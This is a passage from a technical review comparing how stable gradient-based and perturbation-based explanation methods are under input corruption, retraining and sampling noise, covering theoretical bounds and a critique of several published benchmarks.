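Most of this early work used photographs and changes designed to do damage. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, added corruption that occurs in clinics: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. They used three datasets (skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays). They applied eight explanation methods to four convolutional networks and two other methods to four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. None of the ten methods was perturbation-based.

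Repetto and colleagues also searched for worst-case changes to 100 images per method, moving each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range and keeping the predicted class. They compared maps using structural similarity, plain distance, and a measure of regional agreement, which slightly blurs both maps and compares how each one spreads its total score over the image.

The table shows their results averaged over the four convolutional networks and three datasets. Higher agreement, higher similarity and lower distance indicate more stable explanations.

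| Method | Low contrast: agreement | Similarity | Distance | Worst case: agreement | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.79 | 0.47 | 13.7 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 15.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.50 | 12.1 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 12.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.76 | 0.67 | 9.1 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 12.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.72 | 7.7 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 10.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 6.3 |
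| Grad-CAM | 0.84 | 0.85 | 21.8 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 62.9 |
| FinerCAM | 0.84 | 0.85 | 21.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 63.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 21.0 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 64.3 |

FinerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are variants of Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad did best on all three measures (agreement, similarity and distance) against worst-case changes. With lower contrast, Grad-CAM++ had the best agreement and similarity, while SmoothGrad had the smallest distance but the lowest agreement.

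Distance is the least useful column for comparing methods, because a modest change adds up over many pixels in Grad-CAM's broad bright areas and LIME's superpixels. The agreement measure has the opposite problem, because unrelated maps can score quite well on it. Before any blurring, two maps that each highlight a different random half of the pixels would score 0.5. This may be why the plain gradient scores fairly well on agreement but worst on similarity.

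SmoothGrad's scores are nearly constant across image changes that should have different effects. For the ResNet50 network on skin images, its similarity was 0.62 for worst-case changes and lower contrast, and 0.61 for JPEG compression and speckle. A likely explanation is that SmoothGrad drew new random noise for each map, and that most of the difference between maps was sampling error, as it may have been for LIME in the 2018 digit test. SmoothGrad's input stability may therefore be better than the table suggests.

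The contrast results are the easiest to interpret because lowering contrast changed the networks' accuracy by at most about two percentage points, except for one network that lost five points on X-rays. On skin images, JPEG compression reduced accuracy from 91–93% to 73–83%, and speckle reduced it to 72–75%. Grad-CAM++'s average similarity on skin images was 0.84 with lower contrast, 0.70 with JPEG compression and 0.66 with speckle. These averages cover every test image, including those whose predictions changed, so they don't separate the effect on the explanation from the effect on the model.

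The network matters as well as the method. With lower contrast on skin images, Grad-CAM++ had a similarity of 0.89 to 0.95 on three of the convolutional networks and only 0.58 on the fourth, ConvNeXt. (DeepLIFT and gradient times input have identical figures on ConvNeXt under all nine natural conditions, so this network probably says nothing separate about DeepLIFT.)

On the transformers, the results were similarly split between AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and LibraGrad, which corrects how gradients flow through a transformer. Measured by similarity, AttnLRP was clearly more stable under worst-case changes. Under natural corruption of skin images, LibraGrad had higher regional agreement in all twelve comparisons, while AttnLRP had higher similarity in nine.

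### Retrained models

Gradient-based explanations can also vary from one model to another. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two classifiers can make the same decision for every input and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. The proof takes an unrelated function, adds a constant wherever the original model's decision is positive, and subtracts one wherever it is negative. The constants are large enough to make the new model's decisions match the original's. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a function's gradient, so the new model has the unrelated function's gradients away from the decision boundary. The theorem doesn't extend to models with the same numerical output everywhere, because their gradients would also be the same.

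To see whether this happens with ordinary training, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the random seed, and another 500 that differed by a single training record. They compared plain gradients between pairs of models on the same test record and, for reference, between different records within one model. The figures are the average overlap of the top five features.

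| Dataset | Same record, different seeds | Same record, one training record changed | Different records, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese credit default | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

On German Credit, two retrained models' explanations for the same applicant shared an average of 1.35 of their top five features, hardly more than one model's explanations for two different applicants shared. The dataset has only 800 training records, and at least two of 24 models disagreed about the prediction for 57% of test records, so some of the explanations should differ. Both predictions and explanations were much more consistent on Adult.

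Very small datasets can make gradient-based explanations extremely unstable. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to pick out biological features linked to heat stress in coral. It reports that when only the training seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than random selections would. A simple statistical test selected the same features every time. The gradient rankings mostly reflected the network's random starting weights, so the paper withdraws a biological conclusion from its earlier versions.

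In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained the same network twice on chest X-rays and compared the maps from eight gradient-based methods. SmoothGrad's maps had the lowest structural similarity between the two trained copies, 0.18 on one dataset and 0.27 on the other, even though SmoothGrad was the most robust to worst-case input changes in the later study by Repetto and colleagues. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, which evens out local fluctuations in one network's gradients but can't make two networks rely on the same pixels.

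XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, had the highest similarity, at 0.64 and 0.84. But when Arun and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two different X-rays usually resemble each other. Some of XRAI's consistency therefore comes from the layout of the image, regardless of what the network has learned.

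Retraining also affects explanations that are not gradient-based. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared gradient-based, relevance-propagation and perturbation-based explanations across networks of similar accuracy. Of the sources of randomness it examined, the starting weights reduced the stability of explanations the most. Explanations sometimes differed even between models that made the same predictions.

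## Which family should be more stable in theory?

Neither family is more stable in general. Perturbation-based methods have a stability guarantee that requires weaker assumptions about the model. But most of them have to use sampling, and the comparison then depends on the shape of the model, the number of features and how far the samples spread from the input.

Two explanations of similar inputs can differ because the inputs differ or because the random draws do. Write $e(x)$ for the explanation a method would give with unlimited samples, and $\hat e(x)$ for the one it gives with $n$. If sampling errors average out to zero and each explanation uses fresh draws, then the expected squared difference splits in two:

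$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat e(x) - \hat e(x') \rVert^2 = \lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert^2 + \frac{V(x) + V(x')}{n}$$

Here $V$ is the variance that a single sample contributes. The first term is sensitivity to the input, which shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach each other, unless the explanation is discontinuous there. The second term is sampling error, which stays the same size even when the inputs are identical.

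### A guarantee for removing features

Lin and colleagues deal mainly with the first term, for methods that remove features, such as occlusion and SHAP. Their main assumption is that the model's output cannot change too fast. The model's Lipschitz constant, $L$, is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input anywhere, and it is finite for most neural networks. The guarantee is

$$\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert \le g \cdot h \cdot \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

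where $g$ depends on how the method fills in removed features and $h$ on how it turns the outputs into scores.

Suppose the input moves by a distance $\delta$. If removed features are replaced with fixed values, or with background values drawn independently of the remaining features, removing features cannot increase this distance. The output for any coalition therefore changes by at most $L\delta$, so $g = L$. Occlusion and SHAP scores are averages of differences between two outputs, one with the feature and one without. Each score therefore changes by at most $2L\delta$, and a list of $d$ scores by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L\delta$, so $h = 2\sqrt{d}$.

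For the lender with two limits, $L = 1$, so the change from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) can move occlusion and SHAP scores by at most 0.04. The same change flips the plain gradient.

Filling in realistic values weakens the guarantee. If an applicant's income changes, the plausible values for a missing debt figure change too, and this adds a second source of movement. The factor becomes $g = L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features responds to the known ones. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a positive correlation $\rho$, the formula that Lin and colleagues derive comes to

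$$M = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}}$$

This is 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.54 at 0.9, and infinite when the features are identical.

LIME is harder to cover because Lin and colleagues found no simple formula for its usual weights. Their calculations show that, with the default settings, it behaves much like the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all coalitions equally, so its factor $h$ is also about $2\sqrt{d}$. But this result applies to a simplified LIME with no penalty on large coefficients, no feature selection and, for images, fixed patches. The full method can drop a feature abruptly or redraw its superpixels, and the guarantee does not cover either change.

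The guarantee is also loose. Lin and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression with four synthetic features, using random input changes of length up to 2. The largest changes in the Shapley values stayed below the theoretical limit and grew in proportion to $L$, as expected. But if the fitted weights matched the ones that generated the data, $L$ was about 1.48 and the limit was about 5.9 times the input change. For an input change of length 2, the limit is then about 11.8, whereas a vector of four Shapley values of a probability, each between −1 and 1, cannot move by more than 4.

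Having more features makes this worse. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, $h$ is 56. Scoring 49 square patches instead of individual pixels reduces $h$ to 14, because the number of patches then replaces $d$. The steps in a random forest's output make $L$ infinite, so there is no guarantee for the forests that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested.

### What gradients need

The plain gradient is stable only if the model's slope changes slowly. Limiting how fast the output changes doesn't guarantee this. A ReLU network's output has such a limit, but its gradient usually jumps at the creases between its linear pieces. The slope can also change fast in a smooth model, such as $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$.

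Integrated Gradients can have the same problem. In the lending example with a baseline of (0, 0), the straight line to (1, 1.01) runs entirely through inputs where income is the binding limit, so the scores are (1, 0). The line to (1.01, 1) runs entirely through inputs where the other limit binds, so the scores are (0, 1). Averaging along a path helps when the path crosses many creases, but not when a small change in the input moves the whole path across one.

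The removal methods therefore have the weaker requirement, provided the inputs have a limited range, as pixels do. Over a limited range, a function whose slope changes at a limited rate can't become arbitrarily steep, so it meets both conditions. Over an unlimited range, the function $x^2$ meets the gradient condition but fails the other, because its slope changes at a steady rate but grows without limit.

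A family of methods that needs weaker conditions for a stability guarantee may still produce less stable explanations. For a linear model, for example, the plain gradient is constant, while occlusion and SHAP scores vary with the input.

The same contrast appears when the model changes instead of the input. Lin and colleagues prove that if two models' outputs differ by at most $\eta$ on every input, their occlusion or Shapley scores differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\eta$. No such bound holds for gradients. For example, the outputs of $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but their gradients differ by up to 1.

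The condition "every possible input" is demanding because removing features often creates unrealistic records. Lin and colleagues built two logistic regressions for data in which two features were always equal. One model gave a weight of 5 to the first feature and none to the second, and the other did the reverse. The models agreed on every realistic record, but their Shapley values could differ a lot when removed features were replaced with fixed or unrelated values. With realistic replacements, the difference was close to zero. Realistic replacement therefore has a stronger guarantee than the other two methods when the model changes, although its guarantee is weaker when the input changes.

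### One explanation, two ways to estimate it

Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood changes the comparison. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients at points drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the input $x$. C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME, fits a linear function to the model's outputs at the same kind of points. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent.

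The proof is short for one feature. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, $\mathrm{Cov}(a, f(a))/\sigma^2$. For SmoothGrad, let $p$ be the normal density. Its derivative is $p'(a) = -(a - x)\,p(a)/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(a)] = \int f'(a)\,p(a)\,da = -\int f(a)\,p'(a)\,da = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (a - x)\,f(a)\,p(a)\,da$$

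The last integral is the covariance again, so the two answers are equal. Statisticians call this identity Stein's lemma. The same argument works for several features, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance.

With unlimited samples and the same $\sigma$, SmoothGrad and C-LIME are equally sensitive to the input, so any difference between them in practice is sampling error. Both are stable if there is a limit on how steep the model gets, even if its slope changes quickly. The removal methods also rely on this limit on steepness.

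Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it requires a model whose output has no jumps, because integration by parts fails at a jump. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022), a paper about training robots in simulation, shows this with a step from 0 to 1. The gradient is zero at every sampled point, so its average is zero. The line fitted at the step has an expected slope of about $0.4/\sigma$, which is the true slope of the smoothed output. SmoothGrad would be perfectly stable on a random forest because it would give every feature a score of zero.

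### A constant that is too small

Agarwal and colleagues also bound the shared sensitivity. Their second theorem shows that if the model's gradient is never longer than $G$, the expected explanation changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of change in the input.

The function $|x|$ is a simple check. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so $G = 1$. SmoothGrad's expected score at $x$ is the share of sampled points to the right of zero minus the share to the left:

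$$e(x) = 2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1, \qquad e'(0) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx \frac{0.80}{\sigma}$$

This is more than the $0.5/\sigma$ that the theorem allows. For example, when $\sigma = 0.05$, the score changes at a rate of 16, but the supposed maximum is 10.

The proof is off by a factor of two. It uses the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This distance has two common definitions, one half the size of the other. The proof starts with the larger version and then applies Pinsker's inequality, which holds for the smaller one. Correcting this gives $G/\sigma$.

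*Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) had already proved a sharper limit on how fast a smoothed convex function's gradient can change, and showed that an absolute-value function reaches it. For normally distributed noise, the limit is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G/\sigma$, which equals the rate in the check above.

The rest of the theorem still holds. The limit doesn't depend on the number of features, and halving $\sigma$ doubles it. A wider neighbourhood therefore gives a better guarantee, but the explanation then describes more of the model than its behaviour at the point in question.

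### When sampling favours the fitted line

In the rippled model, two estimates of the same quantity can behave differently. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the neighbourhood covers several ripples, which cancel out, so the expected score is almost exactly 1 at every input for both SmoothGrad and C-LIME. The remaining variation is all sampling error.

Taking a derivative multiplies the ripple's height, 0.01, by its frequency, 100, so the gradients that SmoothGrad averages have a standard deviation of about 0.71. The line is fitted to outputs that depart from a straight line by at most 0.01, and that error gets divided by the width of the neighbourhood. The standard errors are

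$$\text{SmoothGrad: } \frac{0.01 \times 100}{\sqrt{2n}}, \qquad \text{fitted line: } \frac{0.01}{0.05\sqrt{2n}}$$

With 100 samples, these come to about 0.07 and 0.014. SmoothGrad would need 2,500 samples to match the fitted line.

This is still a big improvement on the plain gradient. For two inputs where the plain gradient is 2 at one and 0 at the other, the SmoothGrad scores would typically differ by 0.10 and the fitted slopes by 0.02.

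If $\sigma$ is 0.01, the neighbourhood is too narrow to average out the ripple. The expected score from both methods swings between 0.39 and 1.61 as the input changes, and taking more samples won't reduce that swing. SmoothGrad becomes the more precise of the two, because the gradient varies less over such a short distance.

Researchers who estimate slopes for other purposes have found the same pattern. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) compares averaged gradients with an estimate that is closely related to the fitted line and uses only a function's values. Averaged gradients had lower variance on quadratic functions but could have higher variance on rapidly oscillating cosines. Suh and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation of one block pushing another. Gradients worked better when the contact between the blocks was soft, but function values worked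 better when it was stiff.

### When sampling favours gradients

Now take a smooth curve, $f(x) = cx^2/2$, at $x = 0$. The gradient at a sampled point is $ca$, which varies only because the point does. Its standard deviation is $c\sigma$, so SmoothGrad's standard error is $c\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The fitted line has to find its slope from outputs that bend upwards on both sides, and a few more points on one side than the other will tilt it. For large $n$, its standard error is

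$$\frac{c\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[z^2(z^2-1)^2]}{n}} = \frac{c\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{10}{n}} \approx \frac{1.58\,c\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The line needs 2.5 times as many samples as SmoothGrad for the same precision.

The gap widens with more features. Suppose the output is the sum of $d$ such curves, one per feature. Each gradient still reports every feature's slope separately, so SmoothGrad's error per feature stays at $c\sigma/\sqrt n$. Each output, on the other hand, is one number that mixes all the features, and the bending due to the others acts as noise. The fitted line's error per feature becomes

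$$c\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d+4}{2n}}$$

With 100 features, the line needs 52 times as many samples. It also can't be fitted at all with fewer samples than coefficients.

The published guarantees depend more strongly on the number of features, $d$, for perturbation-based explanations than for gradient-based ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of samples, with everything else fixed, grows with $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad and with $d\ln d$ for C-LIME. Suh and colleagues show that the variance of a value-based estimate is at most proportional to $d/\sigma^2$, however steep the function is. The variance of averaged gradients has a limit that depends on steepness instead. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* explains that this limit does not depend on $d$.

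A perturbation-based estimate should thus be more stable for a steep model with few features, and a gradient-based one for a smooth model with many features. Agarwal and colleagues ran experiments of the second kind. They trained small neural networks on a synthetic dataset with two features, data on Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy (15 features) and records of online shopping sessions (11 features). The networks used ELU units, which bend smoothly where ReLU units have a kink.

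The average distance between SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations shrank as the number of samples grew, and was small by 100 samples. To measure input stability, Agarwal and colleagues made ten slightly changed copies of each test record and took the largest change in the explanation. For SmoothGrad, this change leveled off at about 200 samples, sooner than for C-LIME and at a lower value. The two methods have the same expected explanation, so the extra change in C-LIME's explanations must have come from sampling error, not from the sensitivity to the input that the test was meant to measure.

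On the bankruptcy data, where Agarwal and colleagues tried $\sigma^2$ of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, both methods also converged with fewer samples when the neighbourhood was smaller. They had predicted from their theory that very small neighbourhoods would need more samples, and they suspect that the theory's worst-case assumptions explain the mismatch. The quadratic example supports them, because both errors are proportional to $\sigma$ on a smooth curve, so a narrower neighbourhood gives a more precise score.

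### Stable and wrong

Steep but continuous models create a subtler problem, which Suh and colleagues call empirical bias. Suppose a credit model's output rises from 0 to 1 over an interval only 0.0001 wide. For an applicant in the middle of that interval, the correct smoothed slope with $\sigma = 0.05$ is about 8.

The climb affects SmoothGrad's score only if a sampled point lands on it, which has a probability of about 0.0008 per sample. With 100 samples, 92% of runs miss the climb and give a score of 0. The others usually give a score of 100, because one gradient of 10,000 enters the average. The expected score of about 8 is right, but hardly any run comes near it. The fitted line gives about 8, with a standard error of 0.6, because every output depends on which side of the climb its point is on.

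In a rerun test, SmoothGrad would give the same score twice about 85% of the time, and that score would nearly always be 0. Judged by how often repeated runs agree exactly, it would look better than the fitted line, whose scores vary a little every time. Checking the variation within a single run wouldn't usually reveal a problem either, because in most runs all 100 gradients are zero. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off at actual jumps, where gradient-based estimates typically have lower variance but may be biased.

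### Which conditions favour which family

The table compares the two estimates for the models in this section, assuming many samples. The ratio is the number of samples the fitted line needs for each one that SmoothGrad uses, so a ratio below 1 favours the fitted line.

| Model | Features | $\sigma$ | Line's variance ÷ SmoothGrad's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb of width 0.0001 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
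| Ripple | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Ripple, averaged over positions | 1 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| Sum of ripples | 100 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Quadratic | 1 | any | 2.5 |
| Sum of quadratics | 100 | any | 52 |

Even on the ripple, where the line is clearly more stable with one feature, SmoothGrad is more stable with 100. The two are level at about 25. For a photograph with 150,528 values, fitting a line to single pixels is impractical with any realistic number of samples, which is one reason LIME groups pixels into patches. For a credit model with ten columns and sharp thresholds, a perturbation-based estimate may well be more stable.

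More samples reduce both methods' sampling errors at the same rate, so they don't change which method has the smaller error. The difference matters less as the number of samples grows, until only the methods' shared sensitivity to the input remains. A gradient usually takes longer to compute than an output, so SmoothGrad's advantage is somewhat smaller when both methods are given the same computing time.

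When SHAP evaluates every coalition with fixed replacement values, there is no sampling error, and the guarantee from Lin and colleagues applies unchanged. Drawing replacement values from background data adds an error that doesn't shrink as the two inputs get closer. For outputs between −1 and 1, about 2,950 draws are enough, by Lin and colleagues' formula, to estimate one coalition's average output to within 0.05 with 95% probability. Sampling the coalitions adds a further error, which the formula doesn't include.

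Theory therefore gives no general reason to expect perturbation-based methods to be unstable, though Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola called the instability unsurprising. It does give a reason to expect instability from LIME with 100 samples, the number they used in their companion paper.

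## What have later comparisons found?

No single method, and neither family of methods, ranks first in every later comparison. SmoothGrad ranked first in one test and close to last in another by largely the same researchers. LIME ranked last on photographs and first on film reviews. Much of this variation comes from how each test was designed.

Studies that test both families under the same protocol are fairly rare, partly because perturbation-based methods require running the model so many times. Neither Tan nor Repetto and colleagues tested any perturbation-based methods.

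### Two tests on tabular data

In *Rethinking Stability*, Agarwal and colleagues compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a random control. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of three datasets (German Credit, COMPAS and Adult). SmoothGrad was the most stable, by an average of 12.7%, on the measures that divide by the change in the model's internal values or in its raw outputs. They don't say which method was most stable on the measure that divides by the change in the input.

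The 12.7% is hard to interpret because Agarwal and colleagues plot the scores as logarithms and do not say whether the percentage refers to the logarithms or to the ratios themselves. If another method's natural logarithm were 5, a logarithm 12.7% lower would mean a ratio 47% lower.

The measure exaggerates changes in scores near zero, which may also have favored SmoothGrad. Gradient times input gives a score of zero to any yes-or-no feature whose value is 0. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give scores near zero to many features that are close to their reference values. SmoothGrad's scores are average slopes, which can be far from zero in both cases.

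Agarwal and colleagues then ran a larger test for *OpenXAI*, with the same methods and up to 1,000 records from each of eight datasets. The table gives some of their results for neural networks, using the measure that divides by the change in the network's internal values. The figures are logarithms, and lower values mean more stable explanations.

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP | LIME | SmoothGrad | Random |
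|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.98 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 11.77 | 11.73 | 11.47 | 12.77 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 2.94 | 3.78 | 3.96 | 9.94 | 9.76 | 10.28 | 11.51 |
| Adult | 1.97 | 3.98 | 4.02 | 12.01 | 9.67 | 13.98 | 12.03 |
| COMPAS | 2.83 | 3.96 | 4.30 | 10.39 | 15.13 | 17.21 | 12.88 |
| Synthetic | 2.51 | 4.23 | 4.13 | 9.74 | 20.60 | 30.62 | 10.80 |

Integrated Gradients came first on all eight datasets. SmoothGrad, which won the earlier test, came last among the real methods on five. The three gradient-based methods that don't use random draws beat LIME and SHAP on every dataset, and did so with logistic regression too. But SmoothGrad is also gradient-based, so the results split by whether a method uses random draws.

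The size of the input changes explains this. The noise setting was 0.05 in the earlier study and 0.00001 in OpenXAI, where it changes a typical record by roughly 0.002% of its length. Dividing a method's usual sampling error by such a small change gives a large ratio. If the scores varied by 1% between runs, the ratio would be 0.01/0.00002 = 500, whose natural logarithm is 6.2. The plain gradient never scored worse than 5.73 on the input version of the measure. OpenXAI therefore mostly tests how stable LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad are when rerun on the same input.

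Restarting the sequence of random draws for each copy would have prevented the problem. Agarwal and colleagues set every method's random seed to 0, but their results suggest that the sequence didn't restart. With identical draws for both inputs, SmoothGrad on a logistic regression should respond about as smoothly as the plain gradient, but on the synthetic data it scored 9.69 on the input measure, against 2.49 for the plain gradient.

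The same arithmetic largely reconciles the two studies. Noise of 0.05 is 5,000 times larger than noise of 0.00001, and the natural logarithm of 5,000 is 8.5. Subtracting 8.5 from SmoothGrad's 11.47 on German Credit leaves about 3.0, close to the plain gradient's 3.06. The correction is rough because the two studies' formulas differ and larger steps cross more of a network's creases.

Some scores in the table are far worse than random, possibly because one extreme record supplies almost the whole average. SmoothGrad's score of 30.62 on the synthetic data has a standard error of 1.00, as do its scores on the other two measures. If Agarwal and colleagues averaged the ratios before taking the logarithm, such a record would produce an error of exactly that size. The measure divides by the length of the original explanation, so a record where the network's output is nearly flat can produce an enormous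 ratio. The median would be a better summary.

Integrated Gradients' lead also needs qualifying. Agarwal and colleagues omitted the method's final multiplication by the distance from the baseline, so its scores were average slopes rather than contributions. On the measure that divides by the change in output, it led on only four of the eight datasets, while the plain gradient led on three and gradient times input on one.

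### Images, scans and point clouds

Klein and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used three datasets each of ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object's surface as a set of points. The table gives the average rank of nine methods over the six stability metrics, where 1 is the most stable. Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, averages gradients along paths from many randomly chosen baselines.

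| Method | Family | Images (of 17) | Scans (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | Gradient | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Plain gradient | Gradient | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 6.5 | 9.8 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 9.0 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Gradient | 11.2 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
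| Grad-CAM++ | Gradient | 12.3 | 10.3 | – |
| LIME | Perturbation | 14.5 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| KernelSHAP | Perturbation | 14.5 | 14.5 | 9.0 |

LIME and KernelSHAP shared last place on images. Unscaled measures penalise broad superpixel maps, but that only partly explains the result. Both methods also ranked 16th or 17th on the three relative measures, which adjust for scale. Occlusion did much better, ranking ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM++.

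Klein and colleagues report that a method usually keeps its rank across datasets and networks within a data type. The main exceptions are the Grad-CAM family, whose ranks vary between networks, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which behaves differently on transformers. Ranks are less consistent between data types. For example, KernelSHAP rose from joint last on images to level with DeepLIFT on point clouds. Klein and colleagues still describe the stability of both LIME and KernelSHAP as very low on all three data types, which understates KernelSHAP's stability.

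The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of method. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked first on the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but between 11th and 13th on the other four metrics. Occlusion ranked second on continuity, but 14th or 15th on the first two. A study that used only one of these metrics could have rated either method as excellent or poor, depending on the metric.

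Two further results make it harder to generalize about either family of methods. Expected Gradients and KernelSHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet on images one ranked first and the other tied for last. Klein and colleagues also found that adding SmoothGrad to other methods did not substantially improve stability.

The LIME and KernelSHAP results depend partly on how Klein and colleagues divided each input into pieces, using a grid or superpixels. They tuned such settings by eye for each dataset, and say that tuning the division for individual inputs takes a lot of time. A better division might have improved both methods' ranks.

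### Rotated, shifted and compressed photographs

For the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME on about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (everyday scenes that usually contain several objects). They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one transformer (ViT-B/16). They applied their five kinds of image change and scored only the pairs that passed their prediction filter.

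The table gives the average scores, where higher is more stable. The combined score is the average of the three separate ones.

| Method | ImageNet: structural similarity | ImageNet: rank agreement | ImageNet: top-100 overlap | ImageNet: combined | CIFAR-10: combined | COCO: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
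| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM had the highest combined score for every pairing of dataset and network. Its coarse maps help its score. On these convolutional networks, it computes a 7-by-7 grid and stretches it over 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The ranking of 150,528 values then reflects only 49 numbers, and small local changes average out before they reach the map. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar likewise compare the grid to a filter that removes fine detail. A fairer test would first average the other methods' maps over the same 49 squares.

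LIME ranked last only because of its structural similarity score. When the other two scores are averaged without it, LIME ranks above GradientSHAP on all three datasets and is within 0.01 of Integrated Gradients on ImageNet and COCO. LIME's top-100 overlap was higher than that of both methods on every dataset. On ImageNet, LIME shared about 13 of its 100 highest values between the original and the changed photograph, compared with 11 for Integrated Gradients, 7 for GradientSHAP and 48 for Grad-CAM.

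This doesn't show that LIME is more stable than those two methods, because top-100 overlap is a poor measure for it. With about 100 superpixels per image, an average superpixel contains around 500 pixels, or 1,500 values across three colours, and LIME normally gives them all the same score. The top 100 values therefore usually lie within one superpixel, and which ones are selected depends on how the software breaks ties.

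The rank scores also need careful interpretation, because the rescaling gives unrelated maps a score of 0.5. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, LIME's 0.582 is a correlation of 0.16 and Integrated Gradients' 0.603 is 0.21. A correlation of 0.16 means that LIME lost most of its ranking, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe it as comparatively well preserved. Only Grad-CAM, at 0.93, largely kept its ranking.

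Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar ranked GradientSHAP below Integrated Gradients, whereas Klein and colleagues ranked it above. The baselines probably explain the difference. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave GradientSHAP a single baseline of zero, which makes it roughly Integrated Gradients estimated from random points along the same path. This adds sampling error without the benefit of averaging over many baselines.

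The benchmark also favours Grad-CAM because it doesn't correct the misalignment of rotated maps. A 15-degree rotation moves a pixel 50 pixels from the centre by 13 pixels, and one 100 pixels away by 26. These shifts are enough to destroy the overlap between two finely detailed maps, but both are smaller than the width of one Grad-CAM cell.

The misalignment also undermines one of the benchmark's main findings. Averaged over the three gradient-based methods, the combined score was 0.497 for rotation and shifting and 0.557 for brightening and noise. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes destabilise explanations more. They acknowledge that this mostly compares rotation with noise, because few predictions stayed the same after brightening and hardly any did after shifting. Misalignment alone could account for the gap of 0.06.

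Several of the reported figures cannot all be right:

- The highest retention rates for any network and dataset were 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for shifting, 9.0% for brightening, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for compression. Even a dataset with the best rate for every change would average only 40.8%, but the reported average for ImageNet is 63.3%.
- With 0.6% retention, the largest dataset's 40,000 images would leave about 240 pairs. The reported minimum is 553.
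- ResNet-50 had the lowest Grad-CAM score on ImageNet, at 0.790. The average over all four networks cannot then be 0.722.

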